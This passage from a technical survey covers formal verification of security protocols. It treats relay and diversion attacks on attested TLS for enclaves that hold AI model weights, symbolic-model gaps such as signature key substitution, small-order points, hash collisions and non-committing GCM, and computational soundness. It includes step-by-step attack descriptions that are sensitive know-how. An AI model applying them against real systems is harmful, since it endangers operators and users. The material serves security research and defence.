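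Sardar (2025) gives a separate result for each goal. In both designs, the report cannot be altered and the attestation key, the temporary key and the client's encryption key all stay secret, but server authentication fails. A designer who had checked only the goals about reports and keys would have had a correct proof, even though the protocol can connect a client to a server other than the one it intended to reach.

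Diversion gets much worse once an attacker has the attestation key of a single enclave anywhere. He can divert the client to that enclave's machine, run his own software there, and sign a report with the measurement the client expects. The client will accept such reports until somebody revokes the key's certificate, and a hostile operator who extracted the key from his own machine has no reason to disclose the compromise.

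Sardar recommends using both the certificate and the report, so that the attacker has to break the particular machine the client wants. This is difficult because the TLS message that proves possession of a private key has room for only one key. Sardar also leaves open who should issue a lasting identity to a virtual machine in the cloud, and how the matching private key would get into the enclave.

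### Relay: a stolen key and a report that fits two connections

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, then used ProVerif to reanalyze the TLS-a model in which diversion was already fixed, looking for attacks that would remain after this repair. They found a relay attack that they say the previous analysis could not find.

In the main version, the attacker has the enclave's temporary private key. The diversion work had treated the secrecy of this key as a goal, and the goal held. The new model has a rule that leaks it. The attack then goes as follows:

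1. The client sends its ClientHello, with $g^x$ and a nonce, and the attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker opens his own connection to the genuine enclave and passes on the nonce.
3. The enclave returns a report that contains the nonce and its temporary public key.
4. The attacker answers the client with a value $g^z$ of his own, forwards the report, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
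5. The client finds the right measurement, its own nonce, and a valid signature from the key in the report. It sends its secret, encrypted with keys derived from $g^{xz}$, which the attacker can compute.

The two connections have different shared secrets, but the report contains neither, so it is consistent with both. If a design binds only a nonce, the attacker doesn't even need the stolen key, as in the flawed version of the example protocol.

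*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the attack on Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in enclaves. The weakness affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. The developers completely redesigned their attested TLS in version 0.7.0 but did not remove it.

### Seven ways to bind, three goals

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven choices for the report's data field. To say what a good choice should achieve, they wrote one formula with three versions:

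$$\forall ev,x,y.\ \ \mathsf{Client}_X(ev,x)\wedge\mathsf{Server}_X(ev,y)\Rightarrow x=y$$

Goals G1, G2 and G3 each require that if a client and a server both associate the report $ev$ with a connection, their connections have the same key. In G1 this key is the shared secret $g^{xy}$. In G2 it is the client's handshake key, which depends on the full contents of both opening messages. In G3 it is the client's application key, which depends on everything up to the server's Finished message. G3 implies G2, which implies G1.

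The results below come from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and it represents its authors' position, not an IETF consensus. The "TLS nonce" is the random value in every ClientHello, the "attestation nonce" is a separate number for the report, and the "early exporter" is a value TLS derives from the ClientHello alone.

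| Data in the report | Designs that used it | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS nonce | Meta's original specification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce | None listed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key | None listed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry prototype, Meta's updated specification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
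| Early exporter | None listed | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Version 6 of TLS-a | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The authors' proposed repair | None listed | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The G1 column is somewhat uncertain. Sardar (2026) wrote to several IETF mailing lists in March that all seven choices fail even G1, but Sardar and colleagues wrote in an earlier revision of their draft that the early exporter achieves it. It is not obvious why it would, since the ClientHello contains only the client's half of the key exchange. The ProVerif files are public, so anyone can rerun them. The G2 and G3 failures do not depend on which claim about G1 is right.

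The proposed repair adds a new cryptographic value to the report and changes the message in which the server signs the handshake. It achieves G2, which the paper considers insufficient. The handshake key protects only the client's closing message, before the server has authenticated itself, while the application key protects the secrets.

They suspect that, without further assumptions, no design can reach G3 with attestation only during the handshake. The TLS application key depends on a hash of the handshake messages, including the one that carries the report, so the report would have to contain a value computed from the report itself.

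Attestation after the handshake avoids this circularity because the application key already exists. The authors believe that it can reach G3, and in April 2026 Sardar listed no known attacks on it. This is weaker evidence than a proof, and Sardar co-authored the draft that proposes this approach. In February 2025 he also suspected that an early draft for post-handshake attestation was open to both forms of diversion.

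The models cover only handshakes without stored keys in which only the server authenticates itself. The attack on draft 10 of TLS 1.3 combined client authentication with resumption from stored keys, and these models leave out both. The paper makes no claims about other configurations. An attack found in a restricted model still counts, but the "holds" entries in the table apply only to the restricted case.

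A reader also cannot tell from the word "relay" which property a tool has checked. *PRA-TLS*, from October 2026, checks the binding between host identity and code, which is closer to the repair for diversion than to G3. To know whether such a proof covers a stolen TLS key, a reader has to check whether the model includes a rule that leaks the key.

### Both attacks on the example protocol

In the example protocol, the report in step 2 contains $(\text{key},m,pk,n_D,n_E)$. The measurement m is the same on every machine that runs the agreed code, and D cannot learn from the rest of the report which machine produced it. An attacker can therefore forward D's nonce to an enclave in another country, or in his own home, and D will encrypt W to that enclave.

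Both goals survive this. W is still inside an enclave with measurement m, and such an enclave still computes R from W and T. But the diversion changes what a proof with exceptions is worth. The formula in the previous section said that W stays secret unless the attestation key $a$ leaks, as if there were only one. In reality every chip $c$ has its own key $a_c$, and D accepts a report from any of them. The provable statement is:

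$$\mathsf{Secret}(W)@i\wedge\mathsf{K}(W)@j\Rightarrow\exists c,k.\ \mathsf{Leak}(a_c)@k\wedge k<j$$

As soon as one chip anywhere leaks its key, the right-hand side is true and the formula promises D nothing. D would prefer a version in which the event also records the chip that D meant to use:

$$\mathsf{Secret}(W,c)@i\wedge\mathsf{K}(W)@j\Rightarrow\exists k.\ \mathsf{Leak}(a_c)@k\wedge k<j$$

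The example protocol does not satisfy this property. For it to do so, D would have to know in advance which chip will run the evaluation and check that the report comes from that chip. IETF participants have asked how a client can obtain trustworthy chip identifiers. Two organisations planning an evaluation with a cloud provider could probably exchange these identifiers beforehand, unlike visitors to a public website.

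A leak of the enclave's temporary private key $s$ does more damage here than in attested TLS. D encrypts W directly to $pk$, so an attacker with $s$ can record the upload and decrypt it, even months later, without having to relay anything.

TLS prevents this attack because it derives session keys from $g^{xy}$, not from the signing key. An attacker with a stolen signing key has to intervene while the connection is being set up. Suppose D and E each open a TLS connection to the enclave, which signs the handshake with $s$ and sends the same report. This setup is the combination of nonce and public key in the table, and the five-step relay gives the attacker W.

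To stop the relay, the enclave can send its report after the handshake. Both ends first compute a value $e$ from the secrets of their connection, using a function that TLS provides for such purposes, and the enclave then sends D a report over $(\text{key},m,e,n_D)$. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different values, $e_1$ with D and $e_2$ with the enclave. The enclave's code will only report $e_2$, but D expects $e_1$, so D does not send W. E needs a separate report for its own connection.

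Gu and colleagues achieve something similar without changing any TLS messages. The report covers the server's share $g^y$, and a client-side gate holds back the client's Finished message and all its data until the report passes verification. A stolen signing key alone should not defeat this design, because the attacker would also need the secret $y$.

Neither fix lets D determine whose machine the enclave is on. Diversion and relay are separate problems, and a model that includes a fix for one can still allow the other.

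### How realistic is the stolen key?

The case against worrying is that whoever can extract a private key from an enclave can perhaps extract the weights as well, and then no protocol will help. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry on Cocos AI in an open vulnerability database, the attacker must first obtain the key through physical access, transient execution attacks or side channels. The entry rates the attack as local and highly complex, but the severity score is still 7.5 out of 10 because a successful attack exposes so much.

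However, a key can leak while the enclave's memory stays private. The operator may have supplied the key, or the enclave may have generated it from predictable random numbers. The draft by Sardar and colleagues cites an AMD flaw in which some processors returned insufficiently random values and signalled success. It also notes that AMD's firmware signs whatever the virtual machine puts into the data field without interpreting it. A valid report therefore does not prove that the enclave is the only holder of the key it names. In these cases, a binding to the connection would protect the weights where a binding to the key would not. I think this is reason enough to include the leak in the model, since it takes only one more rule.

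### The dispute at the IETF and the vendors' response

The charter of SEAT, the IETF working group that discusses attested TLS, requires formal analysis. According to Sardar, no IETF group's charter had required it before. The TLS group also has a review process for formal analysis, and Sardar presents the relay attack as evidence that such reviews are useful. Meta had commissioned an extensive security review of its system from the firm Trail of Bits, but the review used no formal methods and did not find the attack.

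Supporters of attestation during the handshake replied to the relay argument in January 2026, before the vulnerability record appeared. Yaron Sheffer announced a thorough rewrite of the TLS-a draft, with a new binding between report and connection meant to stop relay. Tirumaleswar Reddy wrote that this draft and the rival one for attestation after the handshake aim for the same core security properties and both prevent relay. In the same thread, Jiang (2026) argued that the group needs both approaches. A device that proves its state once to fetch its secrets benefits from a check during the handshake, while a sensitive command on a long-running connection needs a fresh report when it is issued.

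Sardar and colleagues reject the claim about relay. They write that the rewritten draft's binding still contains no shared secret and violates G3. They also report that other participants reproduced the attack by changing one value in the public ProVerif model. The rewritten draft also allows attestation after the handshake. They accept that this may prevent relay, but then see no benefit in attestation during the handshake that would justify its complexity.

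Some of this is a disagreement about what to prove. The January version of the rewritten draft says its purpose is to bind the TLS authentication key to an attestation session. That may be enough if one assumes the key stays secret, but G3 is supposed to hold even if the key leaks. The supporters do take relay seriously. In March, Reddy (2026) announced a further draft because checking a report and a key separately can allow key substitution or relay. The rewritten draft, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), was still under discussion in August.

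Several developers have changed their plans. In February 2026, Cocos AI published a post that acknowledged the attack, described the limitations of its design and set out a plan to fix them. No patch existed when the vulnerability record was published in March. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype, and the editors of the original TLS-a draft withdrew it. Privasys, a smaller vendor, archived early attestation in two of its TLS libraries in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. According to the September draft by Sardar and colleagues, Contrast and Meta's system still attest during the handshake and remain vulnerable. Meta has updated its specification, but the new version uses a nonce and a public key, a combination that fails all three goals in the table.

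The draft's claims about severity deserve more scepticism than its attacks. It lists 14 published advisories, but three of them describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and several others describe one flaw in different Privasys products. At least two seem to concern other kinds of error. Cocos AI's software could accept a report with an empty data field, and Contrast's generated policies could miss some substituted software images. The draft compares its score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on enclave hardware, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. But the relay attack on Cocos AI needs a stolen key, and a hardware attack is one way to steal it. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes the flaw to one way of binding reports to connections, not to the hardware's root of trust. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells a competing design,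 but his description fits the published attacks.

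## Which attacks on real cryptography does the symbolic model leave out?

The attacks on attested channels would work even if every cipher and signature were flawless. Other attacks exploit the difference between real cryptography and the equations that model it. The standard symbolic model cannot express these attacks because it assumes that primitives have no properties beyond their equations. Dax (2025) calls this the perfect-cryptography assumption in *Advancing Security Protocol Verification*. For encryption, it means that someone without the key can neither read nor alter a message, and that two different messages never produce the same ciphertext.

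The symbolic model leaves out several kinds of attack, including those that use partial information or guessing. The length of an encrypted upload shows roughly how large the AI model is, and an attacker who gets a tenth of the weights has gained something, but in the symbolic model he either derives the weights W or he doesn't. On a home Wi-Fi network, an attacker can record a handshake and try passwords on his own computer until one fits. A symbolic model that represents the password as a fresh name rules this out, unless the modeler adds rules for guessing.

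The equations also omit algebraic structure, such as the fact that anyone can multiply $g^x$ by $g^y$ to get $g^{x+y}$. Finally, they cover only the inputs that the modeler anticipated. For example, an equation for checking signatures describes what happens with a properly generated key, but not with a key that an attacker crafted.

### Signatures that verify under a second key

In the symbolic model, $\mathsf{check}(\mathsf{sign}(x,a),\mathsf{pk}(a))=x$ is the only equation for signatures, so each signature verifies under exactly one public key. The standard definition of a secure signature scheme is weaker. It requires only that nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message under an honestly generated public key. It does not restrict keys that the attacker generates.

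Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Seems Legit*, point out that with RSA signatures and some forms of ECDSA, an attacker can take another person's signature and compute a new key pair under which it also verifies. They model this with a function that turns a signature into a private key:

$$\mathsf{check}(\mathsf{sign}(x,a),\mathsf{pk}(\mathsf{fake}(\mathsf{sign}(x,a))))=x$$

In a stronger version, the old signature verifies under the new key for a different message of the attacker's choice.

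An early draft of ACME, the protocol the certificate authority Let's Encrypt uses to issue website certificates, was open to the stronger version. The authority sent the site's owner a random token. The owner signed it and published the signature in the site's DNS record, where the authority checked it. An attacker could request a certificate for the same site and get his own token. He would then compute a key pair under which the owner's published signature was valid for his token, and register that key. The authority would find a valid signature in the DNS record and give him a certificate for a site he didn't control.

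This attack was reported six weeks before browsers began to trust Let's Encrypt. A ProVerif analysis with the usual equation missed it and rated the vulnerable draft above an earlier, secure one. With the new equations, Tamarin finds the attack in under a minute.

Jackson and colleagues also found new attacks on two protocols that others had formally verified. One was a widely used handshake from WS-Security, a standard for protecting web requests. An attacker could attach his own certificate to a client's signed request, pass the request off as his, and read the server's confidential answer. The other was DRKey, a key exchange for internet routers, whose designers accepted the finding and changed the protocol.

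The example protocol is mostly safe from key substitution, because D and E check attestation reports against a key that the hardware vendor certified, and a substitute key would have no such certificate. The attack would become possible if a designer let uploaders sign their files with keys they register themselves. A stranger could then register a different key that also verifies E's signature and claim E's tests as their own.

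### Diffie–Hellman with unexpected inputs

ProVerif's standard model of Diffie–Hellman has only one equation, which allows the two exponents to be swapped. Tamarin adds inverses and a few other rules for exponents. *Prime, Order Please!* (Cremers and Jackson, 2019) states that both models describe a group of prime size, in which every element except the identity generates the whole group. Many real systems use groups whose size is a prime times a small factor, and these contain elements that generate only a handful of values.

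The popular Curve25519 has elements $u$ with $u^8=1$. If an attacker sends such a $u$ in place of $g^y$, the honest party computes $u^x$, which can take at most eight values. Implementations make $x$ a multiple of eight so that $u^x$ reveals nothing about $x$, but this also makes $u^x$ always equal 1, so the attacker knows the "shared secret" in advance.

On other elliptic curves, an attacker can send a pair of coordinates that is not on the curve. The usual formulas then compute on a different curve, where the problem that protects the key may be easy to solve. Software can check for bad inputs, but Valenta, Adrian and colleagues (2017) observed in *Measuring small subgroup attacks against Diffie-Hellman* that many implementations did not do so properly.

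Researchers had analyzed Bluetooth pairing several times in ProVerif without finding an attack that Biham and Neumann described in 2018. During pairing, two devices exchange curve points and display a short number for the user to compare. The number depended only on the points' $x$ coordinates, so an attacker could change each $y$ coordinate to zero without affecting it. Doubling the resulting point gives the identity, so each device ends up with one of only two possible keys.

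Cremers and Jackson built models in which the attacker can send such points and, within limits, choose the results of computations with them. With these models, Tamarin rediscovered the Bluetooth attack. The analysis also showed that patching only one of the two devices is not enough, contrary to Biham and Neumann's claim, because an unpatched device can still be tricked into pairing with the attacker.

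The new attack was on Secure Scuttlebutt, a peer-to-peer network in which only people who know a user's public key should be able to connect to that user. The attacker sends points of small order to make the first session key predictable. He then needs a valid signature on the victim's public key, which he doesn't know. The signature scheme, Ed25519, makes this possible because under certain malformed public keys, the same signature is valid for almost any message. An earlier Tamarin proof missed the attack because it modeled both the key exchange and the signature scheme as perfect. Modeling only one of them more accurately would not have revealed it.

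Cremers and Jackson carried out the attack on a real client. Some other clients were safe because their cryptographic library happened to reject small-order points. HACL, a formally verified library advertised as a replacement for that library, lacked this check, and its maintainers agreed to add it.

Small-order points also weaken goal G1 from the previous section, which requires only that client and server compute the same shared secret. An attacker in the middle can satisfy G1 by sending small-order points to both sides. Both then compute the same constant, which the attacker knows. TLS 1.3 requires endpoints to abort in this case, and its later keys depend on the whole handshake, so the two sides' keys would differ anyway. A custom channel that tied the report to $g^{xy}$ alone might lack both defences.

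### Hash functions that collide or extend

Symbolic models usually have no equation for a hash function $H$, so different inputs always have different hashes and a hash reveals nothing about its input. Many deployed functions, including SHA-256, process their input in blocks and work roughly like this, where $\|$ means joining two strings and $f$ is a fixed function:

$$H(x\|y)=f(H(x),y)$$

Anyone who knows $H(x)$ can therefore compute $H(x\|y)$ without knowing $x$, which is called length extension. The photo site Flickr authenticated API requests with a hash over a secret and the request. In 2009, researchers showed that an attacker who saw one valid request could add to it and compute the matching hash.

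Older hash functions also allow chosen-prefix collisions. Given any two prefixes $p_1$ and $p_2$, an attacker can compute suffixes $s_1$ and $s_2$ such that $H(p_1\|s_1)=H(p_2\|s_2)$. According to Dax, this takes about $2^{39}$ operations for MD5 and $2^{63.4}$ for SHA-1. Nobody knows a practical method for SHA-256.

For a long time, many cryptographers thought that such collisions would not matter to protocols, because honest parties hash messages that have nothing to do with the attacker's colliding pair. Sigma′, a small protocol with the same logic as TLS, shows why they do matter. A sends $m_A=g^x\|\mathit{info}_A$, B sends $m_B=g^y\|\mathit{info}_B$, and each signs $H(m_A\|m_B)$. The attack runs as follows:

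1. The attacker intercepts $m_A$ and picks his own $x'$ and $y'$.
2. He computes $s$ and $t$ such that $H(m_A\|g^{y'}\|s)=H(g^{x'}\|t)$.
3. He sends $g^{x'}\|t$ to B in A's name, and B answers with $m_B$.
4. He sends $g^{y'}\|s\|m_B$ to A in B's name.

A has seen $m_A\|g^{y'}\|s\|m_B$ and B has seen $g^{x'}\|t\|m_B$. The hashes of these transcripts are equal because appending $m_B$ to both colliding prefixes preserves the collision. Each party therefore accepts the other's signature, and the attacker shares a key with each of them. The attacker has to predict only the length of $m_B$, because a length field in $s$ covers it.

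*Hash Gone Bad* (Cheval, Cremers and colleagues, 2023), which is also a chapter of Dax's thesis, adds models of such weaknesses to Tamarin. The researchers first tried plain equations, such as one that gives two particular constants the same hash. Across 20 protocols, they found only one potential attack this way. Such an equation makes a collision exist in the model, but an attacker needs one that fits the protocol's messages.

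One analysis models hashing as a separate process that may return the same output for different inputs. Tamarin discards every trace with a collision outside the permitted pattern. A script goes through 264 combinations of hash weaknesses and reports the least severe ones that break the protocol.

On five protocols, this method rediscovered the published attacks on Sigma′, Flickr, SSH and IKEv2. It also found a new attack on Sigma′ that needs no length extension and leaves each party believing the other is the responder. Telegram's key exchange held up even when collisions and length extension were both possible.

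Some new attacks on SSH and IKEv2 don't depend on a weakness in the hash function. If a program joins fields without marking where each one ends, then $(a\|x)\|b$ and $a\|(x\|b)$ are the same string, and two parties can sign it while dividing it into different fields. The researchers who found these attacks doubt that they work against real SSH or IKE software, but an early version of the EU's gateway for Covid contact-tracing apps had a flaw of this kind.

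In the example protocol, the developer, D, is best placed to exploit a collision. If D could make two weight files with the same hash, D could have the harmless one tested and sell the other with a genuine report that matches both. This is infeasible with SHA-256 today, but the model would give the same "true" if the code used MD5, for which collisions are practical.

### One ciphertext, two models

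Authenticated encryption keeps a message secret and lets the recipient detect changes to the ciphertext. In step 3 of the example protocol, it would encrypt the bulky weights. The symbolic model's only equation for it is $\mathsf{dec}(\mathsf{enc}(x,k),k)=x$, so decryption with any other key fails.

Common schemes such as AES-GCM don't guarantee this against someone who knows both keys. GCM adds a tag to the ciphertext, and the recipient accepts the ciphertext if the tag is correct. Let $c_1,c_2,\dots$ be the blocks of the ciphertext and a length block, numbered from the end. The tag is correct under both $k_1$ and $k_2$ if

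$$e_1+\sum_i c_i\,r_1^{\,i}=e_2+\sum_i c_i\,r_2^{\,i}$$

where $e_1$ and $r_1$ depend only on $k_1$ and the nonce, and $e_2$ and $r_2$ only on $k_2$ and the nonce. This is one linear equation, and whoever knows both keys can solve it by adjusting a single block. The scheme does not commit to its key.

The following case is constructed, not observed. Suppose a designer worries that publishing $h(W)$ lets outsiders see when D has the same weights tested twice. He changes the protocol so that D uploads $c=\mathsf{enc}(W,k)$ and sends $k$ to the enclave separately, encrypted to $pk$. The final report then covers $h(c)$ instead of $h(W)$, and goes into a public log:

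$$\mathsf{sign}((\text{result},m,R,h(c),h(T)),a)$$

In the symbolic model, $\mathsf{enc}(W_1,k_1)=\mathsf{enc}(W_2,k_2)$ only if the weights and the keys are the same. So $h(c)$ determines W, and a tool would confirm that nobody can open a logged ciphertext to two different models.

With GCM, D can cheat by preparing a harmless model $W_1$ and a dangerous one $W_2$, then building a single $c$ that opens to $W_1$ under $k_1$ and to $W_2$ under $k_2$. At each position in the file, he can choose what one key decrypts to, but the other key then yields noise there. So he puts $W_1$ in the first half and $W_2$ in the second, using a file format that lets the loader skip the noise.

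D sends $k_1$ to the enclave, which tests $W_1$ and signs a good result. Later an auditor asks which model produced that result. D hands over $k_2$, and the auditor decrypts $c$, finds $W_2$, and sees that $h(c)$ matches the log. Every signature is genuine and the enclave worked correctly, but the log does not determine which model the enclave tested.

The simplest repair is to go back to signing $h(W)$, which the enclave computes after decryption. To keep repeat tests private, the enclave can instead sign $h(W,r)$, where $r$ is a fresh random value that it gives only to D. D can then reveal $r$ and W to an auditor when needed. An encryption scheme that commits to its key would also work.

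To make a tool find this attack, a modeler can add a function $\mathsf{two}$ for such double ciphertexts:

$$\mathsf{dec}(\mathsf{two}(x_1,k_1,x_2,k_2),k_1)=x_1$$
$$\mathsf{dec}(\mathsf{two}(x_1,k_1,x_2,k_2),k_2)=x_2$$

In 2023, Cremers, Dax and colleagues collected the known weaknesses of authenticated encryption, grouped them by the property each one violates, and built Tamarin models for the main groups. Dax reports that these models detect both known attacks and previously unnoticed subtleties.

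In 2024, Cremers, Dax and Medinger studied key encapsulation, the method by which D and E send the enclave a fresh symmetric key in step 3. They defined "binding" properties, which state what a shared key or ciphertext determines, and used Tamarin to find which ones a given protocol needs. Without the right property, an attacker who receives a shared key from one party may be able to encapsulate the same key to another. Two connections would then have the same secret, much as they can when an attacker uses small-order points.

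### What refinement cannot do

A refined model covers only the weaknesses that somebody has added to it. Sigma′ passes when the model assumes perfect hashing but fails when it allows chosen-prefix collisions. A proof that covers both cases would still not rule out attacks that use a weakness cryptographers discover later. *Hash Gone Bad*, for example, does not cover the timing attacks that others found against Telegram.

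Jackson and colleagues partly overcame this limit for signatures. Their second model enforces what the standard definition guarantees for honestly generated keys and requires repeated checks to give the same answer. The attacker decides whether a signature passes in all other cases, so the model covers undiscovered attacks that use malicious keys without having to list specific weaknesses. However, the tool may report an attack that no real scheme allows. If none of the listed weaknesses explains the attack, they recommend treating the protocol as "Not Proven". The model still assumes that nobody can forge signatures under honest keys.

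Refined models are also harder for the tools to check. Tamarin took 4 minutes to check the original DRKey with ordinary signatures and 44 minutes with a weakness added. It could finish the secrecy analysis of SSH under weak hashing only after simplifications. Cremers and Jackson could not test on real protocols whether an attacker can confirm guesses about a secret exponent, because this requires comparing two systems. They also acknowledge that a proof in their refined model does not imply security in the computational model.

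### ML-KEM and the existing TLS proofs

Sometimes a protocol adopts a new primitive after the proof. ML-KEM is a key encapsulation scheme that NIST, the US standards institute, chose to withstand quantum computers. An IETF draft proposes letting TLS 1.3 use it in place of Diffie–Hellman. Sardar (2026), in *Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, argues that this replacement breaks the existing ProVerif proofs of TLS.

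Those proofs use the equation that lets $x$ and $y$ change places. With ML-KEM there is nothing to exchange. The client sends a public key, the server returns a ciphertext, and only the client can open it. The model needs a different equation, such as

$$\mathsf{decap}(\mathsf{ct}(\mathsf{pk}(s),r),s)=\mathsf{ss}(\mathsf{pk}(s),r)$$

where $r$ is the server's randomness and $\mathsf{ss}$ the shared secret. The old proofs say nothing about a protocol with this equation.

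Sardar claims that TLS with ML-KEM needs a new proof, not that it is insecure, and he wants the TLS group's formal analysis panel to review the change. By his count, about 25 participants opposed the proposal in the latest call for comments and about 21 supported it.

Some participants objected that the same argument would count against hybrids, which run ML-KEM and Diffie–Hellman side by side. Sardar replies that a hybrid still computes $g^{xy}$, so the old equation applies to that part, and that a computational proof in CryptoVerif already covers the hybrid design. He acknowledges that pen-and-paper proofs exist for ML-KEM alone, so his point is that machine-checked proofs are missing. The symbolic models of key encapsulation from 2024 should make a new proof easier to write.

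However, a new symbolic proof would not settle the main dispute, which is whether ML-KEM itself might break, because the model would treat ML-KEM as perfect. Sardar accepts that formal methods probably cannot help with that question. They can show that a hybrid is secure unless both components fail, while a design that uses ML-KEM alone depends entirely on ML-KEM. This difference matters for model weights because an attacker can record an encrypted upload today and decrypt it once someone breaks the scheme.

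The secrecy argument for the example protocol still holds after the change, because it relies on public-key encryption and never swaps two exponents. But if D and E send their secrets over TLS with ML-KEM alone, they need a proof of that version of TLS, because the older ProVerif results cover a different protocol.

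## When does a symbolic proof imply a computational one?

Adding known weaknesses to the equations leaves out the unknown ones, so cryptographers have also looked for theorems that cover every efficient attacker. In the computational model, messages are bit strings, the attacker is any efficient algorithm, and security is a bound on the attacker's probability of success. A computational soundness theorem gives conditions under which a symbolic proof carries over to this model. A designer whose protocol meets those conditions can run an automatic symbolic tool and get a guarantee in the computational model.

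### Expressions that look the same

*Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (Abadi and Rogaway, 2000) proved the first theorem showing when a symbolic proof implies a computational one. It covers shared-key encryption and an attacker who only reads messages.

Their expressions consist of bits, keys, pairs and encryptions. The pattern of an expression is what an attacker can see in it if he starts with no keys. He collects every key he can reach, opens what those keys open, and sees each remaining ciphertext as a closed box. Consider this pair:

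$$M=(k,\ \mathsf{enc}((\mathsf{enc}(0,k'),0),k))$$
$$N=(k,\ \mathsf{enc}((\mathsf{enc}(1,k'),0),k))$$

The attacker reads $k$ and decrypts the outer ciphertext. He never gets $k'$, so he cannot decrypt the inner one, and both expressions have the pattern $(k,\mathsf{enc}((\Box,0),k))$.

To move to the computational side, replace each key symbol with a randomly generated key and each $\mathsf{enc}$ with a run of a real encryption algorithm. A security parameter $\eta$ sets the length of the keys. Each expression now gives a probability distribution over bit strings, written $[\![M]\!]_\eta$. Two distributions are indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm $A$, the difference

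$$\big|\Pr[A([\![M]\!]_\eta)=1]-\Pr[A([\![N]\!]_\eta)=1]\big|$$

is negligible, which means that it eventually shrinks faster than $1/\eta^c$ for every constant $c$.

The theorem says that $[\![M]\!]$ and $[\![N]\!]$ are indistinguishable if three conditions hold:

- M and N have the same pattern, up to a renaming of keys.
- Neither expression contains a key cycle, such as a key encrypted under itself.
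- A ciphertext reveals nothing about its plaintext, not even the length, and does not reveal whether another ciphertext uses the same key.

Ordinary encryption reveals a message's length, so the parties would have to pad every one to a fixed maximum. For model weights, that means making each upload as large as the largest model anyone expects to send.

The proof turns an attack on the expressions into an attack on the encryption scheme. Suppose $A$ can tell M from N. An attacker on the scheme creates $k$ himself, obtains a ciphertext of either 0 or 1 under an unknown key, substitutes it for the inner ciphertext, and runs $A$. $A$'s output helps him guess the encrypted bit, which a secure scheme rules out. For larger expressions, the proof changes the ciphertexts under one hidden key at a time. If M has $m$ hidden keys, N has $n$, and $A$ succeeds with advantage $\varepsilon$, then at least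 one step yields an attack on the scheme with advantage $\varepsilon/(m+n)$.

### Why a key must not encrypt itself

The expression $\mathsf{enc}(k,k)$ has the pattern $\Box$, just like $\mathsf{enc}(0,k)$, so the symbolic model treats the two as alike. But the proof does not work for $\mathsf{enc}(k,k)$, because the attacker can request encryptions only of messages he can write down, and he does not know $k$.

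This is a real gap, because a scheme can be secure by the standard definition and still fail on this one message. Take any secure scheme $E$ and change it as follows, with padding so that both cases give the same length:

$$E'_k(x)=\begin{cases}1\|k & \text{if } x=k\\ 0\|E_k(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An attacker can trigger the first case only by guessing $k$, so $E'$ is about as secure as $E$. But encrypting $k$ under itself even once reveals $k$. Abadi and Rogaway had no example of a failure for longer cycles, where $k_1$ encrypts $k_2$ and $k_2$ encrypts $k_1$, but their proof does not cover them.

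Key cycles can arise by accident, for example when an encrypted disk holds a file containing the disk's own key. Symbolic tools usually allow them without warning. The dissertation *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Security Protocols* later removed the restriction on cycles by requiring a stronger encryption scheme, and the restriction on message lengths by using a more general logic.

### Turning real runs into symbolic ones

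The attackers in the previous sections intercept and alter messages, which the theorem of 2000 does not cover. Micciancio and Warinschi extended soundness to such active attackers in 2004, for protocols that use nonces and public-key encryption. Cortier and Warinschi (2005), in *Computationally Sound, Automated Proofs for Security Protocols*, added signatures. The method is to translate each real run of the protocol into a symbolic trace:

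1. Let an arbitrary efficient attacker interact with the real protocol. Once all the random choices are fixed, the run is a definite sequence of bit strings.
2. Give every key and nonce of the honest parties a symbol.
3. Parse each message the attacker sends. The translator knows all the keys, so it can open every ciphertext and check every signature, and it replaces the bit strings with terms.
4. Check whether the attacker could have derived each of his terms from earlier messages using the symbolic rules.
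5. If he could not, use his message to break a primitive. Either it contains a signature that the honest signer never made, which is a forgery, or it depends on a secret that reached him only inside a ciphertext, which means that he has broken the encryption.

Forgeries and broken ciphertexts happen only with negligible probability, so nearly every real run corresponds to a trace that the symbolic model allows. If $t$ is the real run and $\hat t$ its translation, then for every efficient attacker there is a negligible function $\nu$ with

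$$\Pr[\hat t \text{ is a valid symbolic trace}]\ \ge\ 1-\nu(\eta)$$

If a tool has proved that every valid trace satisfies a property such as agreement, real runs violate it with probability at most $\nu(\eta)$.

In the example protocol, suppose D receives a report with the right measurement and the attacker's key $\mathsf{pk}(z)$. The hardware never signed such a report, so step 4 fails and step 5 extracts a forged signature. The symbolic proof excludes this case because no rule produces the signature, while the computational proof excludes it because producing it would break the signature scheme.

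Secrecy is harder because its computational definition is much stronger than the symbolic one, which requires only that the attacker cannot derive the secret value. For a nonce, the computational definition gives the attacker two random values at the end of the run and requires that the attacker cannot tell which one the protocol used. Cortier and Warinschi prove that symbolic secrecy implies this stronger property, but only for nonces. They apply their theorems to proofs from an automatic tool called Casrul, including one for Lowe's repaired version of the Needham–Schroeder protocol. Casrul handles a fixed number of sessions, so the computational guarantee covers only that many.

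### Results for any surrounding protocol, and for more languages

Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *A Composable Cryptographic Library with Nested Operations*, give the full version of a stronger result first published in 2003. They compare two software libraries with the same commands. The real library runs actual cryptographic algorithms. The ideal one keeps a database of terms, records who knows each term, and lets parties use only the terms they know. They prove that for every attack on the real library there is an attack on the ideal one that honest users cannot tell apart from it. A designer can therefore prove a protocol secure with the ideal library and then switch to the real one, whatever else is running alongside it.

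Making this true required changes to both libraries. The real library adds a type label to every object, the verification key to every signature, and extra randomness to every ciphertext. The ideal library reveals message lengths and does not let users send secret keys to each other.

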